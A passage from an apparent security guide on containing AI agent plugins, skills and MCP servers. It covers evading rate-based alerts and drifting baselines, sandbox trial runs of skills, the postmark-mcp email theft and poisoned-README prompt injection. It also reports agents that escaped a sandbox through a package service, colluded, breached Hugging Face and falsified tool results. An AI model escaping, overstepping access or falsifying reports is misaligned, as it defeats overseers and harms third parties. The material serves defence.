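The case shows the problem with counting signals as if they were independent. Anyone who publishes a dashboard needs a tunnel, a login and some way to keep them running, so three alerts are hardly better evidence of malice than one. They are still good evidence of what happened, and an investigator can then ask the developer whether it was intentional, though Elastic doesn't mention whether anyone asked.

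Elastic recommends treating the frequent alerts about new processes as background information. It advises against automatically dismissing alerts about tunnels, programs that survive a restart, or passwords in web requests, even when a trusted coding agent caused them. Some events warrant a response on their own, without a sequence of other events. On another machine, a session of the coding agent Cursor tried to extract decrypted passwords and tokens from the Mac's keychain, and the security software blocked it immediately.

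### Attackers who stay below the threshold

A patient attacker can avoid triggering an alert by sending only a little data at a time. Defenders often reply that the threshold still helps by slowing the theft. How much it helps depends on how much data the attacker wants.

Suppose a malicious component makes an average of 4 legitimate calls a minute, and the operator's alert goes off at 15. The component can count its legitimate calls and add enough to reach 14 every minute, which takes an average of 10 extra calls. If each extra call can carry 1,000 bytes unnoticed, the component can send out 14.4 MB a day.

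A second alert on the daily total would slow it further. Under the Poisson model, the component makes about 5,760 calls a day with a standard deviation of 76. An alert at five standard deviations above the average leaves room for only about 380 extra calls a day. The table compares how long different thefts would take:

| Stolen data | With the alert per minute | With the daily alert as well |
|---|---|---|
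| A 40-character cloud key | One call | One call |
| 100 MB of documents | 7 days | About 9 months |
| A 10 GB database | About 23 months | About 72 years |

The defenders' reply is convincing for the database, because the delay gives researchers time to discover the malicious component and the operator time to remove it. A component removed after three hours would have sent at most 1.8 MB. These figures are optimistic, because real daily totals vary much more than the Poisson model predicts. A realistic daily threshold would have to be higher, which would allow faster thefts.

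The reply does not work at all for the key, because one extra call is enough to steal it. The component could even hide the key in a call it would have made anyway. If the operator somehow limited the component to stealing one character an hour, it would still have the whole key in 40 hours. A threshold low enough to catch this would raise an alert on almost everything the component does.

Small secrets therefore need other protection. The operator can keep them outside the sandbox, as with masked credentials, or make them expire quickly. A key that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who takes 40 hours to send it out, but a thief who sends it immediately can still use it for most of that hour.

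A patient attacker can also change the baseline. Axelsson lists this as a weakness of detectors that learn from past behaviour, because an attacker may be able to teach them that misuse is normal. Suppose the operator gets an alert whenever a day's traffic exceeds twice the average of the previous seven days. A component that increases its traffic by 10% a day never exceeds 1.44 times that average, yet after 30 days it sends more than 17 times as much as at the start. A fixed maximum alongside the moving baseline prevents this. The operator should also keep suspicious periods out of the baseline until someone has checked them.

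### When to stop a component and when to ask

After an alert, the operator can stop the component automatically or let it run while a person investigates. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alert wastes effort because so many are false, while ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

The choice depends on how likely the alert is to be real and on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *W* the cost of wrongly stopping the component, and *L* the additional loss if a malicious component keeps running until a person decides. An automatic stop is worthwhile when:

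*p × L > (1 − p) × W*

With 210 false alarms for each true one, an automatic stop makes sense only when *L*, the cost of a delay, is more than 210 times *W*, the cost of a wrong stop. If a wrong stop wastes $5 of work, the delay would have to cost more than $1,050; if it ruins a $500 job, more than $105,000. When an alert is as likely to be real as false, *L* only has to exceed *W*.

The cost of wrongly stopping a session varies greatly. At list prices, half of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded used 61 cents or less in model calls, but the most expensive 1% used at least $178. Killing the agent program also loses the work it has done so far.

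A late stop can also do harm. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes exercises in which AI agents attacked and defended practice networks. In one, the defending agent detected the attack at 32 minutes and contained it at 48. Taking sixteen minutes to contain an attack is quick if the attack moves gradually through a company, but far too slow for a credential stealer.

If a person takes ten minutes to check each alert, 200 false alarms a day take 33 hours to review, more than four people's full-time work. An operator without that many reviewers has to raise the threshold to get fewer alerts, and accept that more attacks will be missed.

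Reversible responses make the choice easier because they lower *W*. For example, freezing a local server's cgroup after a false alarm does little harm unless its connections time out while it is frozen. The proxy can also cut off a component's network access while its local work continues. A remote server is harder to control, since the operator can only stop sending it requests and revoke its access to other accounts.

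A reasonable set of responses might look like this:

| Alert | Immediate response | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A single-purpose server contacts a new address | Block the connection and freeze the server | A person, before the server restarts |
| The same server makes unusually many calls to a permitted address | Slow the calls down | A person, if it continues |
| A coding agent makes an unusual number of calls | Record it | Nobody, unless other signals follow |
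| A coding agent opens a tunnel and sends a password through it | Cut off network access | A person, within minutes |
| A remote server returns errors and the agent keeps retrying | Pause calls to that server | The host, after a test call succeeds |

The user who started the session can often best explain an alert, as in Elastic's case, where the developer presumably knew what the dashboard was for. But the user may have been deceived, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. For alerts about credentials or large uploads, the operator should ask the user for an explanation and have someone else decide whether to restore access.

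## Testing a component in a sandbox before installing it

An anomaly alert arrives when a component is already working with real data. Before installing a component, an operator can run it in a sandbox with fake data and use its behavior there to decide whether to install it. In daily use, a sandbox instead limits what the component can do.

A trial run needs a different sandbox setup from daily use. In daily use, the image resizer's sandbox should contain no secrets and have no network access. In a trial run, the tester wants any theft to happen where it can do no damage, so the sandbox needs fake keys that look worth stealing and a way for the component to try to send them out. If the tester mistakenly approves a malicious component, the daily-use limits still restrict it.

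Attackers can evade scanners that only read a skill's files. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised real malicious skills without changing their behavior, which cut a Cisco scanner's detection rate from 99% to 10%.

Reading files also causes false alarms, because harmless and malicious skills can contain much the same code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations that always ends by running a "backup" script, which sends the presentation to a stranger's server. A real backup tool would do nearly the same thing. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), the Cisco scanner raised at least one alert on 33 of 60 harmless skills.

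### How SkillDetonate works

Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate, a program that has an agent run the skill and judges only the effects:

1. The agent starts in a Docker container and works through the skill's instructions, as it would for a user.
2. A virtual filesystem handles every attempt to open a file. It returns the skill's own files unchanged. In place of a sensitive file, such as an SSH key or a `.env` file, it returns a marker, a made-up string that stands for the contents. It reports other files as missing.
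3. An eBPF program records the system calls the processes make. SkillDetonate uses this record to work out where marked data could have gone. If a process reads a marked file, every file it writes afterwards counts as marked too.
4. If the skill writes new instructions during the run, SkillDetonate passes them to the agent, which follows them in the same session.
5. Two policies judge the result. The confidentiality policy reports marked data that reaches a network address outside an allowlist. The integrity policy reports files written outside permitted folders, and programs that the skill downloads, installs or runs from an untrusted source.

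In a sandbox test, the fake weather skill on ClawHub would have received a marker instead of the agent's secrets. It would then have broken the confidentiality policy by posting the marker to an outside address.

SkillDetonate's marking follows processes and files rather than their contents, so data can't be hidden by encrypting it or by encoding it, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. The process that encodes the data has already read a marked file. However, SkillDetonate can mark too much. If a process reads a key and then writes an unrelated log, the log counts as marked.

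The markers also solve a problem specific to agents, which is that system calls don't show what a language model does with the text it reads. The agent has seen the marker only in the sensitive file, so if the marker turns up in a later command, it must have come from that file.

The tester still has to list the sensitive files, the permitted folders and the trusted addresses in advance. A skill breaks the confidentiality policy when it sends an access token to the service it was made for, unless that service is on the allowlist.

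### Detection rates and false alarms

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a benchmark of skills with planted attacks, and on real malicious skills. They compared it with the Cisco scanner and with an agent that they simply asked whether each skill was malicious. They also tested all three on disguised versions of the skills.

| Test | SkillDetonate | Cisco scanner | Agent's opinion |
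|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attacks detected, average of four versions | 94.8% | 44.5% | 56.0% |
| Real malicious skills detected, average of three versions | 87.3% | 39.4% | 73.4% |
| Real malicious skills detected, undisguised only | 87.6% | 98.6% | 84.1% |
| Harmless benchmark skills flagged | 2.0% | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| Time per skill | 153 seconds | 21 seconds | 38 seconds |

The paper's headline detection rate for SkillDetonate, 97%, covers only three of the four benchmark versions. The rate was 89% on the fourth, which uses a disguise from other researchers. The 95% average across all four is the better figure because it includes an attack that the tool's designers didn't create.

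The Cisco scanner did better than SkillDetonate on undisguised real skills, so the advantage of a trial run is in catching attackers who disguise their skills. The 87% rate is also somewhat inflated. It covers 622 of 703 real malicious skills, because the researchers left out those whose attack they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. An operator can't exclude such skills, and counting them as misses would lower the rate to about 77%.

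The 2% false-positive rate is the least certain of these figures. It is based on three false alarms among 150 harmless skills, which are 50 skills in three versions each. Even if all 150 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be nearly 6%.

The benchmark's harmless skills may also be unusually easy to judge. The Cisco scanner flagged only 2% of them in their undisguised form, while Truong-Le and colleagues found 55%. Part of the gap may come from how each team turned alerts into verdicts, since Truong-Le and colleagues counted a single alert as a positive. But if the choice of skills explains any of the gap, SkillDetonate would probably raise more false alarms on a real marketplace.

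Time is less of a problem because, as Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* points out, the check runs only once, at installation. Testing all 66,157 skills that Zhao and colleagues collected from ClawHub would take one machine about 117 days, but a marketplace that ran 100 tests at a time could finish in just over a day.

### Why the test has to follow the data

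Ji and colleagues also switched off parts of SkillDetonate to see what each contributed. With its tracking of marked data switched off, it judged a skill by its final step alone, such as a connection to an unlisted address. Detection fell only from 97% to 96%, but false positives rose from 2% to 16%, or from three harmless skills to 24.

Harmless skills also access sensitive files and the network. A deployment skill may read a configuration file that contains passwords and later download some documentation. These two events look like theft unless the tester can tell that the passwords were never sent out. Live monitoring has the same problem. An alert that fires whenever a component reads a secret and then opens a connection will catch components that steal secrets, but it will also flag many that do both for unrelated reasons.

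Following newly written instructions matters for detection instead. Without it, SkillDetonate's detection rate for one of the disguised versions fell from 95% to 30%.

A tester also has to separate what the skill does from what the agent would have done anyway. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, ran 6,306 marketplace skills in a sandbox, most of them once and without a comparison. For a smaller group, they also ran the agent without the skill. The agent still used a shell and read environment variables every time, so neither event could count against a skill.

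*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that first works out from a skill's description what the skill should need, then searches its files for anything that goes further. For each suspicious behaviour, the tool runs the same task four times, with and without the skill and, in each case, with and without a decoy that might trigger the behaviour. It reports an effect only if the effect was completed, the agent doesn't cause it without the skill, and the advertised task doesn't require it.

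According to its description, one skill deleted temporary files only after the user confirmed. A scanner that read the skill's files accepted this description. SkillSentry put decoy files in the cleanup folder and ran the task without confirming anything. The decoys were deleted when the skill was on, but not when it was off.

On two benchmarks with both harmful and harmless skills, SkillSentry detected 96% and 95% of the harmful ones and flagged 4.2% and 2.3% of the harmless ones. It took about two minutes per skill on the slower benchmark. Removing the runs without the skill raised the average false-positive rate from 3% to 10%, and removing the check that an effect had happened raised it to 34%. Most of the percentages in this part of the study are multiples of 4, which suggests samples of perhaps 25 skills of each kind, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

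Truong-Le and colleagues measured the value of a trial run more directly. They gave the same language models different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

| Evidence | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's text | 26 of 80 | 21 of 60 |
| Text and file-scanner findings | 52 of 80 | 3 of 60 |
| Text and trial-run record | 17 of 80 | 5 of 60 |
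| All three | 12 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

The trial-run record was the only single addition that reduced both kinds of error. Some of the five false alarms could be correct detections, because many of the skills counted as harmless came from a public list that the researchers hadn't checked for malware.

### How often an alert is correct

Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious, and tests them all with a tool that has SkillDetonate's benchmark rates:

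- 100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms
- 900 × 0.02 = 18 false alarms

About 84% of the alerts are correct. In the earlier continuous-monitoring example, fewer than 0.5% were correct, even though the detector had the same detection and false-positive rates. The difference comes entirely from the share of malicious cases, which is 10% here, compared with one in 10,000 in that example.

That share varies a lot between collections. Koi's audit of ClawHub found 12% in early 2026. In their much larger collection from later in the year, Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills, or about 1%. This is a minimum, since they confirmed only skills that their own scanner had picked out first. The table shows how the share affects the alerts, using SkillDetonate's benchmark rates and the less favourable rates from Truong-Le and colleagues' full system:

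| Share of malicious cases | Alerts correct at 95% detection, 2% false positives | Alerts correct at 85% detection, 8.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 87% | 58% |
| 10% | 84% | 53% |
| 1% | 32% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Even at 1%, an install check is far easier to work with than a live alert. The 113 alerts in the example take 19 hours to review at ten minutes each, and the marketplace does this only once per batch, whereas the monitoring example needed 33 hours of review every day. Wrongly blocking a component also does little harm, because nobody depends on it yet, and the reviewer can spend an hour on a difficult case without giving a thief more time.

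A user who wants to install a skill cares more about how likely a skill that passes is to be malicious. In the example, five of the 887 skills that pass are malicious, so the risk falls from 10% to about 0.6%. With the 87% detection rate for real skills, it falls to about 1.5%. But these figures assume that attackers don't adapt to the test.

### What a clean run can miss

SkillDetonate most often missed a real malicious skill because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was no theft to record. A cautious agent is therefore a poor tester, since it may refuse a step that the user's own agent, running on a different model, would later perform. A malicious skill can also include text that persuades the agent to stop early.

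Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every instruction in a skill. Truong-Le and colleagues instead told their agent to skip dangerous steps and record them. A skipped step counted as evidence against the skill if it came from the skill's own files. This test doesn't depend on the agent carrying out a theft it would refuse to commit, but it brings back some of the uncertainty of judging a skill by its text.

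A trial can also fail because something is missing from the sandbox. Some of the real skills did nothing because they needed a live server, an access key or an account that the researchers hadn't provided. SkillSentry's decoys are meant to fill such gaps. Without them, its F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, fell from 96% to 85%. When a test never reaches the suspicious behaviour, SkillSentry reports "unresolved" instead of passing the skill. Other testers should do the same, because a run in which nothing happened is weak evidence of safety.

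Detection seems to depend heavily on how the tester drives the agent. When SkillSentry ran ordinary tasks without first reading the skill's files for clues, it detected only 8% of harmful skills on one benchmark and 4% on the other, MalSkillBench, which also supplied the real skills for the SkillDetonate test. The two teams used different selections of skills and different standards of proof, but the gap between 4% and SkillDetonate's 87% suggests that installing a skill in a spare virtual machine and asking it to do its job would miss most attacks.

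Pandey and colleagues' survey supports the same conclusion. Half of the skills appeared able to run shell commands, but only one in 12 did so during its trial run. Some included a setup script that changes the agent's configuration, but the agent never ran it because no other file in the skill mentioned it. Their scan flagged 336 skills as threats, 44 in the trial run and 303 in file analysis, with only 11 flagged in both.

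That doesn't mean file analysis is seven times better. About a third of the suspected threats were openly published hacking tools, which don't necessarily attack the person who runs them. The researchers also work on the scanner they evaluated and had no outside check on its verdicts. When they rescanned 89 skills, 16% of the verdicts changed.

Finally, a skill can check for signs that it is being tested and act harmlessly until someone installs it. Ji and colleagues recommend more realistic sandboxes and repeated runs with different instructions, but they accept that no trial is guaranteed to reveal everything a skill does. Repeated runs help when a behavior was missed by chance, but not when it depends on a service that every run lacks.

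### A similar test for MCP servers

Tan and colleagues' audit tool, now called SandScope, checks whether an MCP server leaks private data in the text it returns to the model. A server can do this without being malicious, for example when hostile text causes the agent to call a tool that prints its own settings.

SandScope plants unique values in environment variables, files and the inputs to each tool, then calls the tools and searches their responses for those values. The search recognises a few simple encodings but, unlike SkillDetonate's tracking, fails if the server encrypts or summarises the data.

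In a test on 30 purpose-built programs, SandScope found 16 of 18 planted problems and raised no false alarms on the 12 harmless programs. It missed two programs that contact an attacker's server without showing this in their output. Because the test included only 12 harmless programs, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 22%.

Real servers were harder to run. Of 91 popular MCP projects, only 35 completed a basic scan, and most of the others failed to build or start. The researchers tested 33 of the 35 more thoroughly, and 12 returned at least one planted value. Returning a planted value doesn't necessarily indicate a vulnerability. One server returned a value from its environment, which could have been a password, but another only repeated the tester's own input in an error message.

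The scans also recorded four of the 33 servers trying to connect to the network, although nothing in their tools' descriptions suggested they would. An operator who relied on those descriptions to write an allowlist could miss these connection attempts.

### Using the verdict

Because trial runs are slow, *SkillsMetric* (2026) proposes scanning files first, at more than 100 skills per second, and having a language model review the roughly 2% that remain unclear. A sandbox then contains whatever gets through. This saves a lot of money, but a well-disguised skill may pass the scan and skip the closer checks. A safer approach is to use the scan only to reject skills, and to do a trial run of every skill that passes it.

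The test result applies only to the files present during the test. Ji and colleagues suggest recording a checksum of the skill and comparing it before each use. This check breaks skills that update themselves, which is arguably a benefit, since Zenity's cloned skills turned malicious through later changes. A new version needs a new test, as does an MCP server whose dependencies have changed. The operator can't compare checksums for a remote server.

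A trial run's record of the files, programs and addresses the component used can also serve as a first draft of the permission manifest for the daily sandbox. The draft will leave out any access the component didn't use during the trial, so the component may later request more. The operator should find out why it needs the extra access before granting it.

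## Harm that isolation and alerts do not stop

A component can do harm using only the access its job requires. It can also return text that misleads the agent, run on a machine the user can't monitor, or escape the sandbox through a flaw in a permitted service. The measures described so far miss each of these for a different reason.

### Theft through the service a component is meant to use

In September 2025 a developer published an npm package called postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. According to Koi, which discovered the theft, the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a hidden copy (BCC) of every email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malware, also says the package stole email from that version on.

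The developer had taken the code from Postmark's official server on GitHub and reused its name. Postmark says it had no involvement and had not published its own server on npm.

Koi estimates that 300 organisations lost between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, but calls this a guess. It assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, an email company, reports only 1,643 downloads in total, which is little more than one week's downloads at Koi's rate.

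Koi also says that developers had come to rely on the tool every day. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, developers could have used the harmless versions for only two days before the malicious one appeared. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer later deleted the package from npm, which did not remove the copies already installed.

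Suppose an operator had run this server with every measure in place:

| Measure | Would it have reacted to version 1.0.16? |
|---|---|
| Permission prompt | No. The user approves the agent's email, and the server adds the BCC address afterwards |
| Container or virtual machine | No. The theft needs nothing outside it |
| Permission manifest | No. The honest versions also need the network and a Postmark key |
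| Resource ceilings and rate limits | No. The server still makes one small request per email |
| Egress allowlist | No. The server connects only to Postmark |
| Masked credentials | No. The proxy adds the real key to the request, BCC address included |
| Tripwires | No. The server starts no shell, reads no key files and queries no metadata endpoint |
| Process count | No. It stays the same |
| Anomaly alert on outbound calls | Almost certainly not. Each request grows by a few dozen bytes |
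| Trial run before installation | Only if the tester tried this version and checked who received the test emails |

A decoy key planted in an email might have raised an alarm later, if the thief had tried to use it. The three-day wait that PyPI recommends before installing new releases would have ended too early, because OSV did not publish its entry until nine days after the malicious release.

A sandbox would not have stopped this theft, though Koi fairly criticizes the practice of running MCP servers without any sandbox or containment.

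Comparing the agent's request with the server's would have blocked the first stolen email and raised an alert with very few innocent explanations. When the agent asks the server to email Alice, the host can record Alice as the only recipient. A proxy can then decrypt the server's request to Postmark and reject it if it includes any other recipient.

But each kind of tool needs its own version of this check. A calendar check would cover the guests, and a payment check would cover the account and the amount. Checking the text of an email is harder than checking its recipients. Postmark's server can fill in templates, so the text of a legitimate email may differ from what the agent wrote. A malicious server could change the bank details in an invoice and still pass a check on recipients.

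Without such a proxy, the operator can compare Postmark's record of sent emails with the agent's log once a day. The component can't alter either record if both are kept outside its sandbox. This check finds the theft only after it has happened, but that is better than letting the theft continue for nine days.

Checking the publisher would also have worked here if the operator had looked at Postmark's own documentation, which would have shown that the package wasn't official. According to Koi, the developer used a real name and had a history of legitimate projects, so a background check might have found nothing wrong.

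### Text that turns the agent against its user

Checking recipients doesn't help if the agent itself chooses the wrong recipient. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README (a project's introductory text file) into the model's context.

Suppose the README contains an instruction that anyone who reports a bug must email their customer list to a support address, and the agent follows it. The connector has made one ordinary request to GitHub, and the mail server has sent one email to the address the agent gave it. Neither component has done anything unusual, and both could be free of malicious code.

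If the operator stores what each tool returned, an investigator can find the instruction in the README after such a theft. Anthropic's claim that the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call" and leaves no signal to find is therefore slightly too strong. But somebody has to suspect a theft before they investigate, and an email to a support address is unlikely to raise suspicion.

Anthropic recommends inspecting tool results before the model reads them. A small, fast model can do this, although it adds some delay and misses some attacks. The inspection has to cover trusted tools as well, because a connector that works correctly will still pass on text written by strangers unchanged.

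Hostile text can also outlast the session. If the agent copies the text into its memory file, the host loads it again at the next start, even if the operator has since removed the connector.

### Limits on dangerous combinations

Since no filter catches all hostile text, an operator can instead limit what the agent is able to do after reading it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a rule popularised by the programmer Simon Willison and formalised by Meta as the "Agents Rule of Two". Serious harm typically requires a session to combine three things:

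1. text from sources the operator doesn't trust
2. access to private data or powerful actions
3. a way to communicate with the outside or change something

The rule permits any two of these together and requires human approval for all three. In the README example, the theft fails if the agent can't read the README, can't open the customer list, or can't send email to strangers.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) shows how a program can enforce such a limit. In its example company, an agent that can read the database may not also send external email or make web requests. If other parts of the system grant both permissions, a fixed filter removes the permission for outside communication. The filter doesn't use a model, so hostile text can't override it.

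The paper calls an agent with all three properties "unconditionally exploitable". In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.7, most attacks failed even after 100 attempts, which doesn't support a claim that absolute. But an attacker can keep trying and one success may be enough, so the results still support a limit.

Even when the filter works perfectly, the rule can miss an attack that spans two sessions, because it counts only what happens in one session and memory carries text into the next. An agent might read the README on Monday, with no access to private data, and save its instruction to memory. On Tuesday it could open the customer list and send email without reading any new untrusted text. An operator who applies the rule therefore has to treat memory from earlier sessions as untrusted text.

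The rule also depends on the tools themselves not being malicious. An agent that emails customers using data from an internal database, and reads nothing from outside, satisfies the rule. With postmark-mcp installed, that agent would still have sent a copy of every email to the attacker.

#### What the limits cost

For many tasks, removing one of the three capabilities makes little difference. An agent that fixes a bug, for example, does not need the customer list. But an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders has to read messages from strangers, look up private records and send replies. It cannot do its job without all three, so the operator has to add a person who approves each reply. This brings back approval fatigue, although the person reviews only the final reply instead of every step.

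Another solution is to split the work between two agents. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores the untrusted material and passes short hints to a second, protected agent. The paper tested hint limits of 50 to 200 characters in a version built on a coding agent. Longer hints helped the protected agent complete more tasks but also made attacks succeed more often. With limits of 50 and 100 characters, each task cost about twice as much as with the ordinary agent.

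The study measured usefulness on only 20 tasks, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. Its direction is expected, because any channel wide enough for useful advice can also carry some bad advice. Fifty characters, for example, are enough to name a malicious package. Anthropic warns of a related mistake, trusting a helper agent's summary more than the raw text because the summary came from the operator's own system.

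Larger systems can use information-flow control. The operator labels data by its source and sensitivity, and each label spreads to everything an agent derives from that data. A fixed rule limits where data with each label may go. If one agent reads a private customer list and sends a summary to another, the second agent's output is also labeled private. When many agents exchange messages, most of them can soon carry labels that prevent them from sending anything out.

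*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the arrangement of agents and tools affects this loss of usefulness. Systems that balanced direct communication with separation stayed more useful, but a better arrangement could recover only part of what was lost. The researchers plan to study declassification next, the rules for when an agent may remove a label. Each such rule makes the system more useful but also gives attackers a new target.

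There are few good figures for how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness and increase its delay and token use. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that only 18 of about 92 papers on defences measured all three together with security. One of the better-documented defences, IPIGuard, kept the success rate of attacks below 1% while the agent completed 67.7% of its harmless tasks. The agent would have failed some of the other tasks without the defence too, so IPIGuard made it fail at most a third of all the harmless tasks, and probably fewer. It used 14,605 tokens and took about 14 seconds per task.

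### Servers that run out of sight

If the developer of postmark-mcp had run the server on their own machine and given users only its address, they wouldn't have needed the BCC field. The server would have received the full text of every email and could have saved a copy before passing it to Postmark. Postmark's records would have shown only the intended recipients.

Nobody on the user's side could have recorded the theft. The user's proxy would have logged one connection to the remote server per email, as expected, and a kernel sensor on the user's machine could not have recorded processes on that server. Koi could not have compared version 1.0.16 with version 1.0.15, and OSV would have had no version number to list. The developer could also have turned the copying on for an hour, or for one company, and then off again.

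This case is hypothetical, and there is little public evidence on such thefts. That lack is only weak evidence that they are rare, because researchers found postmark-mcp by examining a package they could download, and a remote server gives them no package to examine.

An operator can still control what the server receives and what the agent does with its replies:

- **Data.** The host can remove anything the server doesn't need. A server that checks spelling can work without the names and addresses in a letter.
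- **Access tokens.** A token that permits only sending email, and expires soon, gives the server less to misuse than one that also opens the inbox. The other service's logs may show its use.
- **Replies.** The host can inspect the returned text for hostile instructions, just as it would for a local server.
- **Decoys.** The operator can send each server a harmless message with its own unique email address. If anyone writes to that address, the operator knows which server to suspect.

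The only complete protection is not to send the data to the server. A decoy can reveal that someone used the data, but it won't detect a thief who reads the emails and does nothing visible. Testing with fake data is also less informative for a server than for a package, because the server's code can change the next day.

### A flaw in a permitted service

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, so no third-party plugin was to blame. OpenAI had set the agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

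The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its internal network so that sandboxes wouldn't have to contact public registries. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to reach the internet.

The agents also used the service to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended.

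Plugins have the same design problem. An operator who confines an MCP server usually leaves it access to a package service, gateway or proxy, because the server can't work without one. That program accepts requests from untrusted code and has connections the code lacks. If the code takes control of the program, it gains those connections.

An ordinary plugin is less dangerous than these agents in one respect, because it runs fixed code, while they could try one approach after another for days. But the plugin's author can search for an approach that works before publishing the plugin, perhaps with the help of similar agents.

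#### What the monitoring recorded

OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts well before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no decision to stop the runs |
| 27 June | An alert reported scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
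| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service | Responders found that agents had administrator access, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert reported unusual use of the package service's accounts | Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |

Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. They first obtained private data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July.

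Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a little over two days after that first theft. OpenAI began stopping the runs about six days later. It acted on an alert about an attack on its own systems, and connected that attack with the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had published an account of the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible.

Even the final response left time for more damage, because responders began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their container. OpenAI reported that all workloads of the research model's family were shut down by 23 July, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

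Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The criticism that it failed to act fits 27 June better, because responders had correctly identified the source of the activity and let it continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

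METR found falsified tool results in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it evaluated. All the falsifications it saw were small tests, but it may have missed better-hidden ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. METR received its transcripts from OpenAI, so the two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Either way, an operator should keep a second record outside the sandbox, for example with a kernel sensor on the host, and compare it with the agent's log.

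#### Would a better sandbox have held?

One reply, which is partly true, is that OpenAI's sandbox had ordinary weaknesses and a better one would have contained the agents. Many sandboxes shared one credential for the package service, which didn't keep its users apart. On 19 July, agents escaped from a container through a publicly known kernel flaw. OpenAI has since required sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate network controls inside and outside them.

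Stronger isolation between the sandbox and its host would not have blocked the agents' first route to the internet. They got online on 8 July, a day before any agent is known to have taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of its virtual machine tried to connect directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it then went through the package service. A component in a perfectly sealed virtual machine could have made the same requests to that service, because the sandbox was meant to allow them.

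Repairing the service didn't stop the agents either. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the paths that agents had exploited and rebuilt the service. Agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

Removing the service would have closed this route, and OpenAI eventually did so. The reply is therefore correct about a sandbox with no outside services, but few useful components can run in one. OpenAI had provided the package service to avoid giving sandboxes a more direct connection.

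An operator can get most of the benefit by copying a fixed set of packages into the sandbox before the component starts. If the component needs a live service, the operator has to treat that service as part of the boundary, with its own sandbox, restrictions on where it can connect, and separate credentials for each component. OpenAI's new rules similarly prohibit high-risk workloads from accessing the internet, either directly or through another system.

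OpenAI offers two further reasons to think its current safeguards would do better. In its tests, the product version's instructions and surrounding software made agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI produced both results itself, after the event, and METR's investigation did not cover safeguards. The results also apply only to models, because a malicious plugin doesn't follow a system prompt and has no written reasoning to monitor.

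OpenAI's new rule for its responders does carry over to plugins. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert from this monitoring is false. The alert of 27 June came from a different monitoring tool, but it was real and responders had found its source. If they had applied this rule to it, the test would have stopped two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.
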